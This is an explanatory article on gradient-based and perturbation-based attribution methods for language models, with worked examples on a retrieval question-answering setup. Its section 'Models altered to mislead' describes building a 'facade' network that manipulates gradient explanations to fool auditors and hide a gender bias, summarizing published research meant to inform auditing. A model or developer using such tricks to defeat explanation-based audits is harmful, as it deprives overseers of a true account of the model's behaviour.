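# Gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations of neural text models, and what they cost to run

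## What a post hoc explanation is and how the methods are classified

A post hoc explanation of a text model is an account of one of its outputs, produced after training and without changing the model. The most common form gives each part of the input text an attribution score, a number that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. A program can then shade the highest-scoring words in a document or list the sentences that seem to have mattered most for an answer.

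Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, trace the demand for explanations to ethics, safety, scientific understanding and accountability, which they regard as perhaps the core reason. When a model has made a harmful mistake, somebody has to find out why after the model is already trained and in use.

Most methods belong to one of two families. Gradient-based methods use calculus to estimate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Perturbation-based methods alter the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Understanding either family requires some knowledge of what a language model computes.

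### What a text model computes

The running example is a retrieval-augmented generation system, which answers questions from documents. A search component fetches 40 sentences of 25 tokens each, giving 1,000 tokens of context. A language model with 8 billion parameters receives this context and a 20-token question, 1,020 tokens in all. It writes a 30-token answer, bringing the whole sequence to 1,050 tokens.

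A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In Llama 3 8B, a model of the size assumed here, an embedding has 4,096 components. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (32 in that model). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding something to the list of numbers at every position in the text. An attention block adds a weighted mixture of information from that position and the earlier ones, using weights called attention weights. A feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the numbers at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits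 into probabilities for the next token.

One run of this computation from input to output is a forward pass. To write an answer, the model has to produce one token at a time, each depending on those before it. An answer that already exists is easier to handle. Because the model computes a next-token distribution at every position, a single forward pass over all 1,050 tokens yields the probability of each of the 30 answer tokens given everything before it. Such a run is a scoring pass. The product of the 30 probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, and its logarithm is a sum:

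log P(answer | prompt) = log P(a₁ | prompt) + log P(a₂ | prompt, a₁) + … + log P(a₃₀ | prompt, a₁, …, a₂₉)

A backward pass starts from one number at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input embeddings. The resulting gradient gives, for each component of each embedding, the rate at which the output number would change if that component changed slightly. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the model's weights, but gradient-based explanations use only the derivatives at the input and leave the weights unchanged.

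One backward pass gives the gradients for all input positions, which is the main advantage of gradient methods. But gradients describe the effect of very small shifts in embedding space, where almost no point corresponds to an actual token. Deleting a sentence is a large change, so the gradient at the original text may not predict its effect.

### Post hoc and built-in, local and global

Developers can build a model whose structure explains it instead of explaining it afterwards. Madsen and colleagues call this approach "intrinsic" and give the example of neural modular networks, which can answer a question about a paragraph by assembling a readable program such as find-max-num(filter(find())). Only part of such a system is transparent, because the process that produces the program may be as opaque as any other network. Intrinsic designs also tend to suit only one task, and Madsen and colleagues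 report that industry rarely uses them. A post hoc method works on an existing model and cannot lower its accuracy.

Critics object that there is no reason to expect a true and simple explanation of a model that nobody designed to be explainable. Madsen and colleagues consider this a valid concern and conclude that each method needs validation. Claims of built-in interpretability also need testing. The standard example is attention weights, which are part of the architecture, yet researchers have reached contradictory conclusions about whether they explain anything.

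Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, while a global explanation describes the whole model, for example how it relates the words of its vocabulary to each other. Madsen and colleagues place class explanations between the two, as summaries of what leads a classifier to one particular label. Attribution scores are local, so if sentence 12 of the context scores highest for one answer, that does not show which sentence will matter for another question.

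### Faithfulness and plausibility

People easily confuse two qualities of a good explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. As an example, the paper describes a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies one for each of the model's decisions. These explanations may read very well, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model computed. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

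In the running example, the model might answer from a fact it learned in training while one of the 40 retrieved sentences happens to state the same fact. An explanation that highlights this sentence would satisfy almost any reader, but it would be false because the model would have given the same answer without the sentence.

Measurements also show that a method can score best on one of these two qualities but not the other. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attribution methods on a sentiment classifier for film reviews. The gradient-based method DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness scores, while SHAP (discussed below) agreed best with the passages that human annotators had marked. The comparison used one dataset and one model, so the ranking may not hold for others.

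Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a concrete goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model. In her synthetic tests of retrieval-augmented generation, token highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of how the model had used its context. She also calls validating faithfulness an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy.

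### The main families of methods

The simplest gradient-based method runs one forward and one backward pass and condenses the gradient at each token into a single number. Refinements multiply the gradient by the embedding, or average it over slightly noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients, the best-known refinement, averages it along a path from a reference input to the real one. The reference input stands for "no information" and is often a set of all-zero embeddings. All these methods need access to the model's internals. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that the interfaces of proprietary models expose neither gradients nor attention weights.

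Perturbation-based methods need only the model's output. Leave-one-out, the most direct of them, removes one part of the text at a time and records how far the output score falls. Occlusion is similar, but it replaces the part with a neutral token instead of deleting it.

Other perturbation methods change many parts of the input at once and use statistics to separate their effects. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates many altered inputs, runs the model on each, and fits a simple surrogate model, usually linear, to the model's outputs. The fit gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution scores.

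SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the parts of a text are added one by one in random order, the Shapley value of a part is the average change in the model's output when that part is added. Computing these values exactly is feasible only for short inputs, because the number of possible subsets doubles with each additional part. Kernel SHAP, a widely used version, therefore estimates them with a weighted linear regression on a sample of altered inputs.

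Attention-based methods take their scores from the attention weights, which a forward pass already produces, so they need very little extra computation. It is doubtful, however, how well these scores explain the model, because a large weight may be applied to a vector of small magnitude, and then little information flows. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, tested attribution methods on six language models with up to 9 billion parameters. When the models had to complete factual sentences, two attention-based methods were on average slightly less faithful than random scores, while occlusion and the product of gradient and embedding were clearly better than random. On two other tasks the attention-based methods beat random scores, but by much less than occlusion or the gradient-embedding product did. Ferrando and colleagues are more favourable to newer techniques that also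 take the size of the vectors into account. These have shown strong faithfulness on classification benchmarks, although the usual way of combining their scores across layers rests on assumptions that have since been criticised.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input. Its rules keep the total constant from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output score. LRP uses these rules in place of ordinary derivatives, but it goes through the layers in the same order as a backward pass, so Ferrando and colleagues treat it as a gradient-based method.

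### Where LIME and SHAP belong

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on explaining language models has no universal taxonomy. The differences in classification are easiest to see with LIME and SHAP, which nearly every survey covers but few classify the same way.

Madsen and colleagues arrange methods in a grid. The rows show the form an explanation takes, such as highlighted input features, counterfactual examples or ordinary sentences, and the columns show how much access a method needs. LIME and SHAP are both in the row for input features but in different columns. SHAP is a black-box method because it only evaluates the model, whereas LIME also needs a dataset from which to draw nearby examples. LIME's column depends on the implementation, however, since later versions create these examples by masking words of the input and so don't appear to need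 a dataset. Attention is in the intrinsic part of the grid.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, separate explanation by simplification from explanation by perturbation. LIME belongs to the first group because it produces a simpler model, while Shapley values and occlusion belong to the second. This boundary is debatable because Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model, and *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) accordingly lists SHAP among the surrogate methods.

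The most mathematical scheme comes from Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they organize the field by five choices that a method has to make:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, which is the input that serves for comparison
- the path along which a method moves from the reference to the actual input
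- the perturbation distribution, which determines which altered inputs count as nearby
- the conservation rule, which fixes the quantity that a method such as LRP passes down through the layers

Sarpong and Commey put SHAP and LIME in different families because SHAP depends mainly on the value function and LIME on the perturbation distribution. They also show that the two are closely related, since Kernel SHAP is LIME with a particular weighting of the altered inputs and no penalty on the surrogate's complexity. Their summary table departs from their four families by giving surrogates a separate row from other perturbation methods.

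Attribution scores depend on the method and on what it compares the input with. For example, a model might multiply two features that both equal 1, giving an output of 1. Integrated gradients with the reference input (0, 0) gives each feature a score of one half. With the reference (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Leave-one-out, with zero as the replacement value, gives both features a score of 1, because the product becomes zero when either is removed. The same happens with two sentences that yield an answer only in combination. All three results are correct, but each compares the actual input with something different. Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

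Other papers classify the methods differently. Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022), in *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, put LIME under input perturbation and give SHAP a category of its own. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) groups methods across the usual families. It puts LIME with plain gradients, because both approximate the model close to the input, and SHAP with integrated gradients, because both compare the input with examples that may lie far away. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the architecture of the model they explain.

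| Source | Where LIME falls | Where SHAP falls |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | input features, needs dataset | input features, black-box |
| Atanasova and colleagues | simplification | perturbation |
| Sarpong and Commey | perturbation family | Shapley family |
| Choudhary and colleagues | input perturbation | separate category |
| *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* | local approximation, with gradients | comparison with a baseline, with integrated gradients |
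| Sun | local surrogate | Shapley methods |
| Ferrando and colleagues | perturbation | perturbation |
| Dhaini and colleagues | perturbation | perturbation |

For someone who has to run these methods, the most useful way to classify them is by whether they send derivatives back through the model or run it forward on altered inputs. LIME, Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out are then perturbation-based, which is also how Ferrando and colleagues and Dhaini and colleagues classify them, and LRP is gradient-based. Methods with "SHAP" in their name can belong to either family. Gradient SHAP, which Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested, is gradient-based because it needs a backward pass to take gradients at random points between the input and a set of reference inputs.

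### The target score

Before choosing a method, an engineer has to decide what to explain. Madsen and colleagues stress that an explanation in terms of input features can account for only one number at a time. This number is the target score. A gradient-based method starts its backward pass from it, and a perturbation-based method measures how it changes.

For a classifier, the natural target is the score of the predicted class. Some question-answering models extract their answer from the text by giving every token one score for being the start of the answer and another for being the end. The target can then be the sum of the start and end scores for the chosen span.

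For a generated answer, a method can explain a single token or the whole answer. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues define attribution for a single token and repeat the procedure for each new token in longer outputs. In the running example, that would produce 30 explanations of one answer, which would then have to be combined. Madsen and colleagues caution that explaining each step separately may not capture how the steps depend on each other. *AttriBoT* (2024) explains the whole answer through its probability to measure how much retrieved sources influence a response.

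The logarithm makes the second option practical. Suppose each of the 30 answer tokens has a probability of 0.8. The answer then has a probability of about 0.0012 and a natural log-probability of about −6.7. Suppose also that the answer names Vienna as the city where two states signed a treaty, and that removing one sentence from the context lowers the probability of the token "Vienna" from 0.8 to 0.01 but leaves the other 29 unchanged. The log-probability of the answer falls to about −11.1, and the full drop of 4.4 comes from that one token. The drawback is that changes at unimportant tokens also count towards the total, so a sentence that merely made a particular phrasing more likely also receives credit.

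Even for a single token, researchers may explain either the logit or the probability, and both are in use. Raising all logits by the same amount changes the token's logit but not its probability. Researchers can also explain the difference between two tokens' logits. Ferrando and colleagues note that a score for one token mixes several influences, such as grammatical fit and meaning, which favour many competing tokens equally. Subtracting the logit for "Paris" from the logit for "Vienna" removes much of what the two have in common. The result helps explain why the model named one city rather than the other, which is often closer to what a user wants to know.

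### The unit

The other decision is which units of text receive scores. A unit can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole passage. The context in the running example has 1,000 units if they are tokens and 40 if they are sentences.

Perturbation-based methods require choosing the unit first, because it determines what to remove. Leave-one-out needs one altered input per unit, so a text divided into 40 units needs 40 altered inputs, compared with 1,000 if it is divided into 1,000 units. The difference is far greater for methods that consider subsets of units, and Madsen and colleagues describe merging several tokens into one feature as part of what makes Kernel SHAP feasible. Removing larger units also does less damage to the text. The context usually still reads as normal prose after a whole sentence is removed, whereas removing one word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, and the model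 may react to the broken grammar instead of the lost information.

Gradient-based methods compute thousands of numbers per token in the backward pass, then combine them into one score per token and, from those, one per word or sentence. For its gradient baseline, *AttriBoT* takes the norm of the gradient over all token embeddings of a source (the square root of the sum of the squared components). A norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a sentence that supports the answer from one that counts against it. It also tends to grow with the number of tokens, which favours long sentences. A signed sum avoids both problems, but positive and negative contributions within a sentence can cancel, so an influential sentence may score near zero.

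Some methods score pairs of units. Sun discusses a fact-checking case in which the claim mentions the most populous county in the USA and the evidence mentions Los Angeles County. Neither phrase is enough to reach the verdict alone, and scoring them separately misses the connection that supports it. Scoring every pair takes more computation, however, because 40 sentences form 780 pairs.

In a question-answering system, the sentence is usually a sensible unit because it is about the smallest piece of a document that a user can check on its own. If the target score is the log-probability of the whole answer, an explanation in the running example consists of 40 numbers, one per sentence.

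## How to compute a gradient-based explanation

Gradient-based methods share one procedure and differ in where they take the gradient and how they condense it. For the running example, with 40 context sentences and a 30-token answer, the simplest version goes as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of all 1,050 tokens and have the software track derivatives with respect to them. The token numbers themselves are integers and have no derivatives.
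2. Run the scoring pass and compute the target score F, here the log-probability of the answer.
3. Run a backward pass from F, which gives every token a gradient vector with 4,096 components.
4. Reduce each vector to one number.
5. Add up these numbers over the 25 tokens of each sentence, which leaves 40 scores.

Training code usually returns a loss, the negative log-probability, often averaged over the tokens. Using this loss as F in the backward pass reverses the sign of every signed score, so sentences that support the answer seem to count against it.

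### Reducing each vector to one number

Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i and gᵢ the gradient of F with respect to it. Plain saliency takes the size of the gradient:

sᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖

The size can be the ordinary (L2) norm or the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values. Gradient times input takes the dot product with the embedding instead:

sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

Suppose embeddings had two components and the gradient at some token were (3, −4). The gradient's L1 norm is 7 and its L2 norm is 5, whatever the token's embedding is. Its dot product with the embedding is 2 if the embedding is (2, 1) and −5 if it is (1, 2). Norms lose this sign, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes.

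The two reductions also measure different things. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the first sensitivity, meaning how much a change in the input would change the output, and the second saliency, meaning the effect the actual word had on the output. Gradient times input estimates how far F would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming F is linear along the way.

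Some software averages the components of the gradient. This average measures how the output changes when the same small amount is added to all 4,096 components, and there is no reason to expect that direction to be meaningful.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) compared the reductions on text classifiers by planting special tokens that determined the label in some of the training examples. They confirmed that the trained models relied on these tokens, then checked whether each method ranked them highest. For BERT, an early transformer that reads the whole text at once, both norms reached a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of nine tasks. Gradient times input scored between 0.29 and 0.59, and the average between 0.34 and 0.46. For an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text token by token, gradient times input found all the single-token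 shortcuts, while the norms had a precision of only about 0.5 on six of the nine tasks.

Gradient norms work well on BERT but less well on newer models. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of why a model preferred a singular or plural verb, counting how often the two highest-scoring tokens included the verb's subject. On the smaller of two BERT models, the gradient norm succeeded in 77.5% of cases and gradient times input in 29.2%. On Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 28.3% and 36.5%, compared with 24.1% for random scores. Gradient times input did better when Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested it on factual sentences, so its quality seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

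Bastings and colleagues also found that, for these simple methods, starting the backward pass from a logit or from a probability made little difference. With two classes, this is because converting the logit to a probability multiplies all gradients by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. With a language model, however, the softmax uses the logits of the whole vocabulary, so the ranking can change.

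Dot products, L1 norms and squared L2 norms can be added up over a sentence's tokens to score the sentence. The sum of ordinary L2 norms, however, differs from the L2 norm of the whole sentence's gradient.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Retrieval often returns several sentences that state the same fact. Suppose that two sentences each state the answer and that either is enough for the model. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when a sentence is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the target score be

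f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

With both sentences present, x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the level where f stops rising. A small change in either input has no effect, so both derivatives are 0. Because of this saturation, plain saliency and gradient times input give both sentences a score of 0, although the answer depends entirely on them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same small network to show that removing one input at a time also fails, because f remains 1 as long as the other sentence is there.

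Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the whole way from a reference input x′ to the real input x:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here gᵢ(z) is the gradient for token i when the model runs on input z, and α goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. In the example, with (0, 0) as the reference, the path runs through the points (α, α), where f equals min(1, 2α). Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each integral is 0.5, and so is each sentence's score.

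The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly the change in f between the reference and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove it for practically all neural networks:

s₁ + s₂ + … = F(x) − F(x′)

Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the path, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass:

sᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)),  k = 1, …, m

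We can then use completeness to check whether m, the number of steps, is large enough. In the example, ten steps give each sentence 0.4 (counting the slope at the bend as 0), so the sum is 0.8 instead of 1. A hundred steps give 0.49 each and a sum of 0.98. The placement of the points also matters. Ten points in the middle of their intervals would give exactly 0.5 each.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if necessary. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation system. Bastings and colleagues found that going from 100 steps to 1,000 barely changed their results.

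Suppose the question-answering system assigns the answer a log-probability of −6.7 with the real context and −36.7 with the reference. The 40 sentence scores should add up to 30. If they add up to 24, the error is 20% and the calculation needs more steps.

Passing the check shows only that the integration is accurate. If the reference in the two-sentence example is (1, 0), f is 1 along the entire path and both scores are 0. Their sum is correct, but the explanation is useless.

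Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit between inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that equals the smaller of its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) from a reference of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, whereas Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

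### Choosing the reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and gets a score close to zero from the model. For text, they use all-zero embeddings. No real token has such an embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a completely unimportant word would, in the limit, have an embedding of zero.

Results on BERT suggest that zero embeddings are not always the best reference for Integrated Gradients. Bastings and colleagues compared them with two special tokens from BERT's vocabulary, the mask token that hides words during training and the padding token that fills up short texts. On long film reviews with a single planted token, precision was 0.59 with zero embeddings, 0.99 with the mask token and 0.28 with the padding token. On short reviews, the figures were 0.29, 0.71 and 0.79, in the same order.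 Zero embeddings gave the same results as gradient times input, so the extra steps brought no improvement. No reference made Integrated Gradients as reliable on BERT as the plain gradient norm.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input also has a reference, which is implicitly zero, as the method's straight-line assumption implies. They suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" In a retrieval system, the natural comparison is with the same question asked without the documents. The reference should then replace only the embeddings of the 1,000 context tokens and keep the question, the answer and any formatting tokens unchanged. The scores add up to what the context contributed, and the unchanged tokens get 0 because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0 for them.

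A reference can produce a low score without being neutral. For example, a context that names Paris as the place of the treaty would make the answer "Vienna" improbable, but the attribution scores would then partly reflect the misleading text. Sundararajan and colleagues warn of the same problem with images altered slightly to deceive the model.

If no single reference is convincing, an engineer can average the scores over several. Shrikumar and colleagues did this for DNA sequences, using shuffled copies of each sequence as references. Other options listed by Sarpong and Commey include the average input, samples from the training data and, for text, a paraphrase. But Arras and colleagues object that in normal use nobody knows the correct explanation, so engineers can't use it to tune the reference. A practical response is to record which reference produced the scores and check whether the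 highest-scoring sentences stay the same with another plausible one.

### Points between real words

The straight path of Integrated Gradients passes through inputs the model was never trained on, because almost no point in embedding space corresponds to a word. The gradients at those inputs may be meaningless.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays near real words. The algorithm starts at the word in the text and picks a suitable next point from that word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the neighbour's embedding so that every component lies between those of the original word and the reference, and repeats the search from there. This adjustment keeps the sum along the path a valid approximation of the integral, and completeness still holds.

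They tested two versions of the algorithm on BERT and two related models, each trained on three sets of film reviews, and report better results than Integrated Gradients and other gradient-based methods in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT with the SST-2 reviews, the first version reduced the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. Masking the 20% of words with the highest scores lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 1.22, compared with 0.95 for words selected using Integrated Gradients.

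The gain is limited because the points are closer to words but still aren't words, and moving every position to some neighbouring word rarely produces a sensible sentence. A curved path can also give different scores to inputs with identical roles, since Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always scores them equally. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) extends the idea by choosing the points differently and using the mask token as the reference.

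### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradients can change sharply between inputs that are almost identical. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed this for an image classifier: the derivatives at a single pixel fluctuated strongly as the image changed by an amount no person could see. They therefore average the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

gᵢ (smoothed) = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ),  k = 1, …, n

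Each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the SmoothGrad paper's experiments on images, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

For text, the method adds the noise to the embeddings. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes a version that computes the norm of each noisy gradient and then averages the norms. It is better to average the gradient vectors first, because averaging norms keeps the fluctuations that the method is meant to remove. For example, if two noisy copies have the gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the norm of the average gradient is 0, but the average of the norms is 3.

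The evidence for SmoothGrad comes mostly from looking at pictures. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct explanations to compare with, and they concede that the scattered highlights in an unsmoothed map might accurately reflect what the network does. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that the added noise also gives some images impossible pixel values, which introduced an error of up to 12.6% in one experiment. With text, almost no noisy embedding matches a word in the vocabulary, so the objection to points between words applies here too.

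SmoothGrad does not solve saturation either. In the two-sentence example with σ = 0.2, the gradient is nonzero only when the noise lowers x₁ + x₂ by more than 1, which happens in about 2 of every 10,000 samples. Smilkov and colleagues suggest averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the input, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of copies.

### DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and gradient-weighted attention

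Other methods need only one backward pass because they change its rules. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) runs the model on both the reference and the real input and records how much each neuron changes. In the backward pass, it replaces the derivative at each nonlinear neuron with the ratio of the neuron's change in output to its change in input.

For example, a network can compute the two-sentence function as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). From (0, 0) to (1, 1), 1 − x₁ − x₂ changes by −2 (from 1 to −1), and the maximum changes by −1 (from 1 to 0). The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.5, even though the derivative at (1, 1) is 0. Each sentence therefore receives a score of 0.5, as with Integrated Gradients.

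In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron's share of the target score is its "relevance". In a linear layer, input neuron i with activation zᵢ receives a share of each output neuron's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢ wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

The weight wᵢⱼ connects the two neurons, and zⱼ is the output neuron's value. Activation functions pass relevance on unchanged. Transformers need additional rules because attention multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights and the vectors they apply to. Standard LRP treats the attention weights as constants. The AttnLRP variant splits the relevance equally between the two, so some of it also flows back through the calculation of the attention weights.

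Arras and colleagues show that neither version needs special backward code. The program can instead rewrite a few operations so that their values stay the same but their gradients change, then compute gradient times input as usual. For the half-and-half rule, it replaces the product a·b with ½·a·b plus a second ½·a·b that it treats as a constant. The result is still a·b, but only half of the gradient flows back. On their hardware, this was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an existing toolbox. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims for a version that works with any architecture by distributing relevance over the graph of operations that the differentiation software already builds.

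On Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP ranked the verb's subject among its top two tokens in 88.4% of cases, compared with 36.5% for gradient times input. It did equally well on the 3-billion-parameter version. On GPT-2, however, standard LRP did better than AttnLRP, and Arras and colleagues cannot yet explain why the model families differ. The test also covers only one grammatical task, using single sentences rather than 40 retrieved ones.

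Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function through different internal steps, and found that DeepLIFT and LRP each gave different scores for the two networks. Both methods therefore violate implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states as the principle that scores should depend only on the function a model computes. As a result, scores may change when engineers rewrite a layer, even if every answer stays the same. For someone explaining one particular model, this seems a smaller drawback than near-random scores would be.

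Gradient-weighted attention corrects attention weights with gradients. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes one such method, Grad-ELLM. Each context token contributes a vector to the output of an attention layer. Grad-ELLM multiplies this vector by a weight for the token and by the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the layer's output. It then adds up the components, sets negative totals to zero and combines the results across layers. Because negative totals become zero, a sentence that counts against the answer cannot receive a negative score. In tests on models from the Llama and Mistral families, Grad-ELLM did well at finding tokens whose removal changes the output, but no method was consistently best at finding a small set of tokens sufficient to preserve it.

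### Long answers

Sundararajan and colleagues explained their translation system one output token at a time and found, for example, that the German "und" depended mostly on the English "and". Huang and Chan caution that noise can accumulate when a method combines many such explanations.

The alternative is to explain the log-probability of the whole answer at once. For gradient times input and for Integrated Gradients with a fixed reference, this gives exactly the total of the 30 separate explanations, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Gradient norms do not add up this way. If the gradients of two answer tokens point in opposite directions at some context token, they cancel when summed before taking the norm, but not when their separate norms are added.

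A less obvious drawback of the sum is that its plain gradients may mainly explain the words that the model was unsure about. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.999, this factor is only 0.001, while a filler word with a probability of 0.5 has a factor of 0.5. Integrated Gradients is less affected because its path usually passes through inputs for which "Vienna" is still improbable.

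Another remedy is to explain only the decisive token, through the logit difference between "Vienna" and "Paris". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formula for gradient times input, which here becomes

sᵢ = ∇ᵢ(logit of "Vienna" − logit of "Paris") · xᵢ

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ. It needs only one backward pass, but somebody has to choose the decisive token and the alternative.

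### Models altered to mislead

A developer who expects an audit may want a model's explanations to be wrong, and can make its gradients worthless while barely changing its answers. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1,000,000 · x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001, but its slope by up to 1,000.

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) manipulated the gradients of BERT-based models. They trained a small second network, the "facade", to give nearly equal scores to all answers but have large gradients at chosen irrelevant words. Adding its outputs to the original model's barely changes the predictions, which were identical 99% of the time for sentiment classification. The facade's weights can be merged into the original model's layers, so the result looks like one ordinary model.

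In sentiment classification, the first word of the text had the highest gradient score in 8.3% of cases before the change and 99.5% after it. SmoothGrad was almost as easy to manipulate, and its share rose from 7.9% to 98.3%. For a question-answering model, the share for gradients rose from 0.5% to 49%. Wang and colleagues also hid a gender bias in a model that predicted from biographies whether someone was a surgeon or a physician. The average gradient score of pronouns such as "he" and "her" fell from 0.017 to 0.006.

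Integrated Gradients was much more robust. Its figure for the first word in sentiment classification rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, and its scores for the pronouns did not fall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to implementation invariance, but that cannot be the whole reason, because plain gradients have this property too. Completeness probably matters more. The facade's output hardly changes between the reference and the real input, so its contributions to the scores must add up to nearly zero, even if its gradients are large. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients, the figure for Integrated Gradients rose to 47.8%.

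An auditor has few good defences against misleading gradients. Further training might remove the facade, but it would also change the rest of the model, so nobody could tell which of the two had changed the explanation. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. Misleading gradients don't affect methods that only run the model on altered inputs. Other attacks exist against LIME and SHAP, but it is unclear whether one model could produce misleading explanations under every kind of method at once.

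## How to compute a perturbation-based explanation

In the running example, a perturbation-based explanation takes five steps:

1. Split the context into units, here 40 sentences. The question and the answer stay unchanged.
2. Decide how to make a sentence absent, for example by deleting it.
3. Create altered prompts in which one or more sentences are absent.
4. Run a scoring pass on each altered prompt, followed by the original answer, and record the target score F.
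5. Convert the recorded scores into one number per sentence.

The model does not write a new answer in step 4, because a new answer might differ only in wording, and its probability would not be comparable with the original's. The methods below differ in which altered prompts they create and how they convert the results, but all depend on the choice made in step 2.

### Making a unit absent

A transformer has no input that means "missing", so something has to take the place of the removed text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five techniques:

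- deleting the tokens, which shortens the text
- replacing each token with the mask token
- replacing each embedding with zeros
- blocking attention, so that the tokens stay in place but no other position can read from them
- filling the gap with likely words from a language model and averaging over the possible fillings

They trained ten versions each of BERT and its relative RoBERTa on two classification datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured the loss of accuracy. Every technique removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from how the tokens were removed. Blocking attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy the least. For BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same reviews, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Filling in likely words was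 regularly more than 10 points worse than the best technique.

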